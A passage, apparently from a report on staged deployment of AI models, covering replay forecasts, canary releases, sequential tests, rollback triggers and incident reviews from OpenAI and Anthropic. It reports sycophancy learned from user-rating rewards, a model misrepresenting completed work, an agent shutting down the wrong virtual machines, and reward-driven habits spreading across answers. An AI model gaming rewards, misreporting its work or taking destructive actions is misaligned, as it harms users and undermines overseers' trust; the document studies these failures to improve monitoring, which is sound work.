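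OpenAI predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with 40% more disallowed sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad answers about mental health. It also expected Sol to misrepresent completed work about 30% less often. OpenAI counted a change as significant if a difference that large would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. If nothing had changed in 20 categories, up to two could be expected to pass that test by chance.

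To check the simulation, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how realistic the replay is, but not whether people would talk to Sol the way they talked to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI didn't score its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, which would have tested the whole method, because it had changed the simulation so much that the old forecasts and the new measurements weren't comparable. It promised to make such checks a priority for future cards. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the attention to real traffic but complained that changes of method had made many results incompatible with those in earlier cards.

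A developer can improve the method without losing its track record. It could keep the old graders running until it has scored their forecasts, or save the simulated replies and grade them again with the new grading instructions.

OpenAI's September system card for Astra forecasts behaviour in internal coding, but its sections on model safety and alignment do not forecast disallowed content in ChatGPT or assess how accurate the GPT-5.6 forecasts were. The model-safety sections of OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include tests with difficult prompts but no replay forecast.

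OpenAI has partly checked a replay forecast for coding agents. When it monitored its staff's use of Sol, the increase in objectionable actions was "of similar magnitude" to the one predicted from the replay. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using an early version of Sol, which made the forecast easier than one based only on the old model's conversations.

### What to replay before a pilot, and what to leave to it

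The hypothetical developer could replay a million old conversations before its pilot begins. That is more than the four-week pilot would contain, and replaying them would expose nobody to the new model's mistakes. A random sample would also include people who never volunteer for pilots, such as Amharic speakers, if they already use the product. The developer could fix common faults first, then use the pilot to study what replay can't show.

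Even a large replay can leave out some users and conversations. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Someone with an embarrassing illness may well choose a temporary chat, so the rate measured in the remaining conversations could be wrong for medical questions.

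Replays can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. At five replies per conversation, a failure at that rate would still occur 25,000 times a week for the assistant. The fatal recommendations about missed tablets occur in one in 5 million conversations, so a replay of a million would probably contain none. The developer could replay many more of these hard contexts and correct for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest, but only for dangers it already knows to look for.

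Replay also stops after one reply, before the user can respond to the new model. If the new assistant sounds more confident, people might stop asking it to check its answers. The old conversations still contain those requests, so the replay would include corrections that no longer happen. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments. But simulated users may not change their habits as real ones do, so seeing how people adapt requires real users.

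New abilities cause a similar problem. If the old assistant couldn't book medical appointments, few people will have kept asking it to, and past conversations won't contain the half-finished bookings, changed dates and cancelled visits that the new one must handle. The developer can write test cases for the booking tool, but it has no past traffic from which to estimate how often each case will occur. So it should leave bookings out of the replay forecast and give the tool to some of its pilot users.

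## How does a canary release decide whether to widen or roll back?

Replay can't show how people adapt to a new model or use tools the old one lacked, so eventually real users have to try it. In a canary release, the developer gives the new version to a small random share of users, keeps a comparable group on the old version, and compares the two. The developer returns users to the old version if the new one does clearly worse, and widens the release if it does well enough. Australian government agencies must release AI systems in phases, for example by splitting traffic between versions, according to *Deploy to a production environment*. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

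### Making the comparison fair

Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, even in traits that nobody recorded. The groups also have to run at the same time. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns against replacing the old version and comparing results before and after. If the change happens on a Monday, the developer may be comparing a working day with a weekend.

The developer should log failures by version. In Google's example, a new version gets 5% of traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The failure rate for the whole service is only 1%, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise. Assigning each user to one version is also safer than assigning each request separately, because one version's answer can change what a user asks next.

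*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how Uber keeps the control group the same size as the group with the new version. When 1% of users have the new version, another 1% serve as the control, and Uber leaves the other 98% out of the analysis. If Uber included them, widening the rollout could distort the result. For example, if the new version's share grew from 1% on a quiet Monday to 50% on a difficult Friday, most of its data would come from Friday, and it would look worse than the old version even if the two were identical.

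Counting the users who send data from each version can reveal a broken experiment. If the developer assigns a million users to each version but receives data from only 990,000 on the new one, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The new version may be crashing on older phones before it can report anything, which would remove the worst-affected users from the data. Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) say in *Safe Velocity* that such a mismatch typically invalidates the results completely.

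Microsoft runs a separate experiment in each group of users, starting with staff and moving through volunteers to the general public. The comparison within each group is fair, but it applies only to people like those in the group. The early groups are also small, so Xia and colleagues look for changes of about 10% in measures such as crashes when testing on staff, compared with 0.5% or less when testing on the public.

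### What to measure

Google recommends choosing perhaps no more than a dozen metrics that reflect problems users would notice. With 12 independent metrics and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%, so the developer has to set a stricter threshold for each metric or accept more needless rollbacks.

User feedback is a poor substitute for metrics. When Microsoft tested a new default view in Word for Android, most people who commented said they really liked it. Engagement rose among the roughly 30% of users who edited documents but fell among those who only read them, and Microsoft redesigned the feature.

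Averages can hide harm too. The average delay before a Netflix video starts can stay the same while very long delays become more common, so *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) compares the whole distribution. An assistant's average quality score could likewise stay the same while its worst answers got worse. For AI agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests also watching for leaked data and unusual patterns of tool use.

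### How many conversations a canary needs

Suppose the old assistant fails in 20 of every 100,000 conversations, and the developer wants to notice if the new one fails in 40. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting a real doubling. This second figure is the test's *statistical power*. If the developer compares the groups once, at the end, each group needs about

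*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

conversations, where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the old and new failure rates. The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 mark off the top 5% and 10% of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The result is about 130,000 conversations per group, with around 26 failures in the control and 51 in the new version.

Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes about the same number of failures however rare they are. If the rates are a hundred times lower, each group needs a hundred times as many conversations, or 13 million. The table compares a canary of 20,000 users with one of 1% of an existing product's 100 million users, each with an equally large control group.

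| Failures per 100,000, old and new | Conversations per group | Time with 20,000 users | Time with 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 130,000 | 4.5 days | 2 hours |
| 20 and 22 | 9 million | 45 weeks | 6 days |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 13 million | 64 weeks | 9 days |
| 0.02 and 0.04 | 130 million | 12 years | 13 weeks |

The last row starts from the rate of fatal recommendations about missed tablets. A canary is therefore good at catching common faults that get much worse, but it often misses small changes and rare disasters.

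These figures also assume perfect grading. If an AI grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 good answers, the measured rates rise to about 120 and 140 per 100,000, and detecting the same difference takes about 560,000 conversations per group.

Zhao and colleagues found that treating repeated conversations with the same user as independent caused too many false alarms. They divided users into ten sets, recalculated the average ten times, leaving out a different set each time, and used the spread of the results to estimate how much the average varies by chance. This brought the false alarm rate back below 5%.

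### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Few engineers will wait until the end of a canary if a broken version may be harming people, so they check the results repeatedly and stop at the first significant difference. But even when the versions are identical, the measured gap between them fluctuates by chance. A 5% test limits the chance that the gap exceeds the significance threshold at one planned check, but engineers who keep checking will stop if it exceeds the threshold at any check. With a standard two-sided test, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%.

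Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015) point out that someone who checks the results after every observation and never stops is certain to get a false alarm eventually. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical, testing after each new pair of observations until each group had 5,000. One standard test raised false alarms in 64 of the canaries, and another did so in 57.

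A *sequential test* keeps the overall chance of a false alarm fixed, however often anyone looks. A simple one for the assistant uses only the order in which failures arrive. With groups of equal size, each failure is equally likely to come from either version if they are equally good. If the new version fails twice as often, two thirds of the failures will be its own. The developer starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every failure:

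- if the new version failed, multiply by (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3
- if the old version failed, multiply by (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3

The canary release rolls back if the score reaches 20. Eleven failures in a row by the new version would be enough, and so would 40 failures by the new version compared with 20 by the old one.

If the versions are equally good, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because the average of 4/3 and 2/3 is 1. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, because if the chance were higher, playing until £20 and then stopping would be profitable on average. So the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the developer checks the score after every failure for years.

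When the failure rate has doubled, this test needs about 90,000 conversations per group on average, fewer than the 130,000 for a single look. But it sometimes needs more, so the developer should allow about 180,000 per group for a 90% chance of detecting the doubling. Because the score is tuned to a doubling, it may never reach 20 if failures rise by less than about 40%.

Johari and colleagues use a more general test that averages such scores over many possible sizes of difference. They report the result as an *always-valid p-value*, which is 1 divided by the highest score so far. If there is no real difference, this value has at most a 5% chance of being 5% or lower when someone stops the test, whenever they choose to stop. Covering more possible differences makes the test somewhat slower. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, detecting the doubling with 90% power would take about 250,000 conversations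 per group, partly because the test also checks for improvements.

These tests have been in commercial use for years. In *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) checked Adobe's version on thousands of real experiments. In Lindon and colleagues' simulation, their sequential test raised no false alarms. At Netflix, it took 65 seconds to detect slower video starts and 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing, where the previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes.

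An AI developer can't expect to detect harmful advice as quickly as Netflix detects that a video has failed to start. Netflix knows within seconds, but a clinician may need hours to judge a medical answer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also reports little formal study of canary releases for AI models whose input data is changing.

### When to widen

A canary that raises no alarm may have been too small to detect a problem, so Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule. The developer decides in advance how large a difference it would ignore, and ends the canary successfully only when the data rule out anything larger. If the developer would tolerate 5 extra failures per 100,000 conversations and both versions fail 20 times per 100,000, it needs about 1.4 million conversations per group, even if it checks the data only once. Justifying a wider release can take more than ten times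 as much data as detecting a doubling of the failure rate.

The developer also has to wait long enough to see different kinds of use. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) recommend in *SQR* keeping half of users on each version for at least a week, because a single day overrepresents heavy users.

In Uber's example, a release goes from 1% of users to 5%, 20%, 50% and 100%, with a day at each step. Zhao and colleagues compared fixed schedules like this with one that widens the release only while the estimated chance of exceeding a set loss stays at or below 10%. They tested both kinds on real data with an artificial fault added. The risk-based schedule detected the fault after 44 hours on average, and the slower fixed schedule after 58. Both exceeded the loss limit in 12% of trials, while a faster fixed schedule exceeded it in 22%.

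LinkedIn calculates the risk of each possible step:

risk = relative change in the metric × share of users affected × share of traffic

The canary release compares this risk with a daily limit on harm, then widens, waits for more data or stops. If the assistant's new version failed 50% more often, but only for the 2% of users in crisis, the risk of giving it 10% of traffic would be 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With a limit of 0.3%, the developer would widen the release and harm the people least able to cope with it. Xu and colleagues avoid this by setting a minimum for each group's share of users. If the developer counted any affected group as at least 10% of users, the risk would be 0.5% and the release would not widen.

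LinkedIn's other settings are less suitable for dangerous faults. It tolerates up to a 20% chance of wrongly judging a step safe, and it widens the release by default if the data are still inconclusive after seven days. Xu and colleagues justify the high error rate by saying that LinkedIn can identify bad changes quickly. A developer that can't do this should keep the release at its current size when the evidence is inconclusive.

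### Writing a rollback trigger

A rollback trigger needs a metric, a threshold, a time window, a person or system to decide, and a deadline for acting on the decision. The assistant's developer could write one trigger for a failure rate and another for a single severe event.

| | Rate trigger | Single-event trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Dangerous medical answers flagged by the AI grader, new version against control | Fatal recommendation confirmed by a clinician |
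| Threshold | Sequential score of 20 | One case |
| Time window | From the first conversation to the end of the canary, with an update every 15 minutes | The whole canary and the four weeks after it |
| Who decides | Software | The safety lead on duty |
| How fast | Everyone back on the old version within 30 minutes | Widening stops at once; decision on rollback within two hours |

Software is better suited to the first decision, which needs speed and little judgement. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes a service that monitors a new model for a set "baking period" after each shift in traffic and can automatically return users to the old one if an alarm goes off. Google's internal system, which Davidovič and Beyer (2018) describe in *Canary Analysis Service*, gives only a pass or a fail, so the release software doesn't have to interpret statistics. People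 have sometimes ignored a fail and released a broken version, so the rollout plan should also specify who may overrule a fail.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the exact versions, the amount of exposure, any alerts and the reason for a rollback. It also warns against letting an agent modify itself during its canary, because the system under observation would no longer be the one that passed the earlier tests.

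One confirmed fatal recommendation should stop the release from widening. A rate trigger is unacceptable for these failures, because the sequential test would need about 55 of them, on average, to detect a doubling of their rate. Davidovič and Beyer also found that relative comparisons work very badly for metrics that are normally zero.

But one case doesn't show that the new version is worse. If both versions make 200 fatal recommendations in a billion conversations, a canary with 1% of traffic has an 86% chance of producing at least one in a week. Sending the canary's users back to the old version wouldn't protect them, so the developer should instead block the dangerous topic in both versions. Rollback makes more sense when only the new version can cause the harm, for example if it has a payment tool that the old one lacks.

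### How much harm happens first?

Even a good trigger lets some harm through:

harm before rollback = exposed conversations per hour × excess failure rate × (hours to detect + hours to reverse)

A canary with 1% of the existing product's traffic handles about 60,000 conversations an hour. If the new version causes 20 extra failures per 100,000 conversations, that is 12 extra failures an hour. The sequential test takes an average of 90 minutes to detect this. If rolling back takes another 30 minutes, the canary causes an average of about 24 extra failures in total.

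The test needs about 90,000 conversations whatever the canary's size, so about 18 extra failures occur while it gathers evidence. A larger canary reaches that total sooner, but more extra failures occur during each minute of delay in grading or reversal.

| Share of traffic | Time to gather evidence | Extra failures with a 30-minute delay | Extra failures with a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 minutes | 24 | 300 |
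| 10% | 9 minutes | 78 | 2,900 |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 320 | 14,300 |

If clinicians grade answers only once a day, keeping the canary small matters far more than improving the statistics. The developer should also rehearse the rollback to confirm that it takes 30 minutes.

### What rollback can't undo

Rolling back only the model may not restore the old product. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back everything a model depends on, including its search indexes and the code that prepares its data. If the new assistant has saved false facts about users in its memory, the old assistant will keep using those facts until the developer removes them.

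Rolling back can't undo some effects. If the assistant shows one customer's medical history to another, going back to the old version prevents further leaks but doesn't make the second customer forget. For this reason, Google leaves data leaks out of its calculation of the harm from a bad release and counts only the time when a service is unavailable. A developer also can't recall weights once other people have copied them, as Stability AI found with Stable Diffusion, so it shouldn't treat a public release of weights as a canary stage.

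A rollback also doesn't undo the actions an agent has already completed. Restoring GPT-5.5 would not have recovered the unsaved work that GPT-5.6 Sol may have destroyed when it shut down the wrong virtual machines. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* calls for transaction controls and planned ways to compensate for mistakes. During a canary, the assistant could hold each e-mail for ten minutes before sending it, move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, and ask a person to approve payments.

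Harm that people notice late is harder to contain, because the release may have widened in the meantime. If the new version gives bad tax advice in one extra conversation per 100,000 and the first complaints arrive after eight weeks, a canary kept at 1% of traffic will have led to about 800 extra cases of bad advice. If the developer had widened the release to everyone after the first week, there would be about 70,000. Switching back to the old version would not correct any of the affected tax returns.

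## Why did monitored rollouts miss faults that users noticed?

A rollback can limit harm only after someone notices the fault. In three incidents between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic checked their changes before release, found too little reason to stop, and then heard from users that the product had become worse. Both companies published unusually detailed accounts of what their checks had missed.

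### A more flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

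OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. It ran fixed sets of test questions, as well as safety tests that mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used it.

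The ChatGPT update scored well in tests, and users liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that they were also more likely to return daily. Staff had doubts, but accounts differ on how specific these were. OpenAI says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' preferences and launched the update. It had no release test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

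Those preferences were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the A/B test measured quality with the same kind of rating used in training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well in the test for the same reason it did well in training.

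By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt late that night, and on Monday 28 April it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. It promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B results look good, to test for sycophancy, to give testers' impressions more weight and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to add an "alpha" stage in some cases, so that volunteers could comment on a model before launch.

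The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely, because OpenAI restored a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained about "the last couple of" updates, but the company wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Claude caused it to give some users worse answers in August and September 2025.

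On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some ordinary requests to servers configured for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

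The other two bugs affected servers that use Google's TPU chips. A misconfiguration on 25 August made models occasionally choose very unlikely words, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. A day later, Anthropic released new code for choosing words and removed a workaround that had been hiding a fault in the chips' compiler, the software that turns programs into instructions for the chip. The fault could remove the most probable next word from a model's options. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on how many requests the server processed together and whether engineers had debugging tools on.

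Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests, performance metrics, spot checks and small canary groups. Its tests didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Claude also runs on three kinds of chip, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so some customers complained while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the bad conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

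The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, observes that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, so a company can't treat each one as an emergency. Anthropic began investigating in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It reversed the misconfiguration on 2 September, corrected the routing on 4 September, and rolled back the new word-choosing code model by model between 4 and 12 September. It promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on live servers, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

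An average can hide a fault like the misrouting. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model completes 80% of tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall success falls by only 0.16 percentage points. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, a canary would need about a million tasks per group to detect that drop. If 16% of requests were misrouted, it would need about 2,800 per group. But a developer that records which kind of server handled each task can compare the two kinds, which takes only about 90 tasks from each.

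### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) traces a new run of complaints, this time about Claude Code, to three changes in the product around the model.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the tool appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how users would feel about the loss of intelligence. Most people stayed on medium even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, yet complaints continued, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. A developer that counted only the people who stayed on medium might wrongly have concluded that they were content.

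On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. A bug made it keep clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. An experiment running only inside the company made the fault harder to reproduce, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

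On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, staff removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

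Some of the useful evidence came from outside Anthropic. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms Laurenzo found are consistent with the report.

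Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact version the public gets, and to run broad tests on each model whenever it changed the system prompt. Changes that might make Claude less capable would go out gradually, after a waiting period.

### Absent and unmeasured faults

A stage can miss a fault because the fault never occurs in it, or because it occurs and nobody measures it. The expected number of failures that a developer detects is

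detected failures = conversations × failure rate in the cohort × chance of detecting each failure

A fault is *absent* if its failure rate in the cohort is zero or so low that no failure is likely to occur. It is *unmeasured* if monitoring has little or no chance of detecting the failures that do occur. A larger cohort adds conversations, and a better-chosen one can raise the failure rate, but neither helps if monitoring cannot detect the failures.

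| Fault | Did it occur during the checks? | What the checks lacked | Days until reversal began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | Yes | A test for sycophancy | 4 |
| Misrouted requests | Probably, at a low rate | A comparison between kinds of server | 30 |
| Strange characters | Unclear | A check for unexpected characters | 8 |
| Lost words (compiler) | Perhaps only under some server conditions | Tests that could tell working servers from broken ones | 9–17 |
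| Less reasoning by default | Yes, and Anthropic measured it | A good estimate of users' preferences | 34 |
| Forgotten reasoning | Rarely, if at all | Long-idle sessions in the public version | 15 |
| Shorter answers | Yes | A broader set of tests | 4 |

The forgotten-reasoning bug is the clearest case of an absent fault. A cohort of outside users on the public version would have included people who returned to a session after it had been idle for an hour. But someone would still have had to notice that Claude had become forgetful. After 26 March, effectively every user was in that cohort, and Anthropic still needed two weeks to find and fix the bug.

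A bigger A/B test of GPT-4o would probably have strengthened the case for launching it. If 52% of people prefer a flattering version in side-by-side comparisons, a thousand comparisons leave real doubt about whether most people prefer it, while 100,000 leave almost none. Including more people in crisis might not have helped either, since someone with a delusion may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it.

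Companies can notice faults within minutes when they measure them. At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began failing. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records a public notice six minutes later, and the incident was over within two hours. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records a notice seven minutes into another outage that September. But requests that were misrouted in 2025 still got answers, so a monitor for failed requests would have counted them as successes.

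*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern at Microsoft between 2020 and early 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and it was often users who found the bad outputs. Part of the difference may be because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. More sensitive alarms would not fully solve the problem, because 11.0% of the monitors' alarms about AI services were already false, compared with 3.8% for other services.

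Testers' unease was the one sign of the sycophancy that OpenAI had before launch. Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be giving test scores and A/B results priority over that unease. This is easier to say in hindsight. If testers feel uneasy about 90% of bad updates and 30% of good ones, and one update in ten is bad, then an update that makes them uneasy has a 25% chance of being bad. That would justify delaying a launch to find out what bothers them, but perhaps not cancelling it. Comments can also mislead, as they did with Word for Android, so neither comments nor metrics should automatically override the other.

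OpenAI's planned alpha stage could help catch faults that monitoring misses. Its volunteers are a poor sample for estimating a failure rate, but they can describe a fault that the developer has no metric for.

### Did staging work, since the companies reversed the changes?

A defender of these rollouts could reply that no developer can test for everything, and that users found the faults and the companies reversed them. OpenAI similarly writes that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Relying on users to find faults can be reasonable when the faults do little lasting harm.

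In all three incidents, however, users found the faults after general release. Complaints and rollbacks limited the harm, while the earlier, smaller tests did little to reduce it. If the imaginary assistant has a fault in 1% of conversations, its four-week pilot produces 8,000 bad conversations, while four days of full deployment produce 5.7 million.

Incident reports alone can't show how well staging works. Companies publish reports about faults that escaped but seldom about those a canary caught, which makes staging look worse than it is. The reports also omit faults nobody has noticed, which has the opposite effect. To judge a stage, an outsider would need the number of faults it caught, the number found later, and an estimate of the harm done before each reversal.

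A developer could also test its monitoring by planting faults. It might secretly route some test accounts to badly configured servers, or give a few informed volunteers a flattering model, and see whether the people monitoring the canary notice. If the monitors find three of ten planted faults, they probably miss many real ones of the same kinds. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic took a step toward this by developing tests that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones.

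Estimating the harm is the hardest part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI had been receiving strange messages from enthralled users since March, so the update can't have caused all of these cases. But OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it couldn't have said how many people the update had hurt, even if the rollout had included every user.

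### After the promises

OpenAI later started measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it used similar scoring in the A/B tests, some of the drop could come from the model learning which answers score well, much as GPT-4o had learned which answers earned a thumbs-up.

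Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns over long conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) cites legal filings that called OpenAI's testing of GPT-5 for such dangers woefully inadequate.

A test for sycophancy won't catch a different fault that nobody has thought to measure. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, which led to a check. A researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but OpenAI wasn't alarmed, and it found the cause only after a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 the following spring. It had been rewarding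 metaphors about such creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the habit had spread to other answers. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest. If OpenAI had been tracking the word, comparing personalities would have shown this at once.

The model's frequent mentions of goblins were mostly harmless, but like the sycophancy, they came from a reward with unexpected effects, and OpenAI first checked for them because users complained. OpenAI caught the fault earlier in GPT-5.5, when employees noticed the mentions in early testing.

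There is less evidence about whether OpenAI now lets behavioural problems block a launch. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company cancelled a release planned for October 2026. This shows that OpenAI will cancel a launch, but not that the behaviour checks promised in 2025 were the reason. The commercial pressure to favour popular models also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

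The promises Anthropic made in 2025 may have helped where they applied. During the 2026 complaints, the company could immediately confirm that the systems running the model were unaffected. The new faults were in Claude Code itself, where the company's tests were still too narrow.

On 1 July 2026, less than three months after promising more gradual releases, Anthropic surprised Claude Code's users again with a version in which the agent asked a question, waited 60 seconds for an answer, and then carried on using its own judgement. In *Claude Code*, Alders (2026) used the tool itself to reconstruct the events from public records and found no mention of the new default in the release notes. A user reported it about six hours after the notes appeared, and Anthropic reversed it on 3 July, faster than any of the spring's reversals. But this fault was also much easier to notice than forgotten reasoning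 or a 3% drop in quality, because users could see an on-screen message that Claude had continued without an answer.

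## Which hazards appear only at scale, and can a stage be built to show them?

The sycophancy in GPT-4o and the bugs in Claude affected people one at a time, so a single tester who used the affected version in the right way could have encountered them. Other hazards exist only when many people use a system, such as the traffic jam the assistant causes when it gives thousands of drivers the same good advice.

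Statisticians use the term *interference* for cases where one person's outcome depends on who else receives the same treatment. A developer can hire a red team to imitate attackers who wait for the launch, but it can't hire enough people to reproduce the interference among 100 million members of the public.

### How a perfect 1% sample gives the wrong answer

Suppose 100,000 people compete for a fixed 20,000 jobs, and applicants who use the assistant are twice as likely to get one as those who don't.

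| Share of applicants using the assistant | Chance of a job with it | Chance without it | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20% | 20% |
| 1% | 39.6% | 19.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | – | 20% |

A canary release to a random 1% would correctly show that the assistant raises those users' chance of a job by about 20 percentage points, but nobody gains once everyone has it. More data from the canary would make the 20-point estimate more precise, but it would still be the wrong forecast for full deployment. Widening the release to 50% doesn't solve the problem either, because half of users' 13.3-point lead over non-users comes from a fall in the non-users' chances.

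*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) provides notation for this. Let *Y*(*t*, *p*) be the average outcome of people with treatment status *t* (1 with the assistant, 0 without it) when a share *p* of their group has the assistant. The canary estimates *Y*(1, 0.01) − *Y*(0, 0.01), but the launch decision depends on *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0). The two are sure to be equal only if other people's use doesn't affect a person's outcome.

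A small stage can also underestimate a benefit. Baird and colleagues give the example of deworming, where treated people soon catch worms again from untreated neighbours. Whatever share of people is treated, those treated do hardly better than untreated people nearby, yet treating almost everyone works. Similarly, if the assistant warns people about a scam, the main benefit may come only when so many people ignore the scam that criminals give it up.

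### Agents that influence one another

AI agents can interfere with one another even if each works well alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls behaviour emergent if a group of agents shows it but no member does individually.

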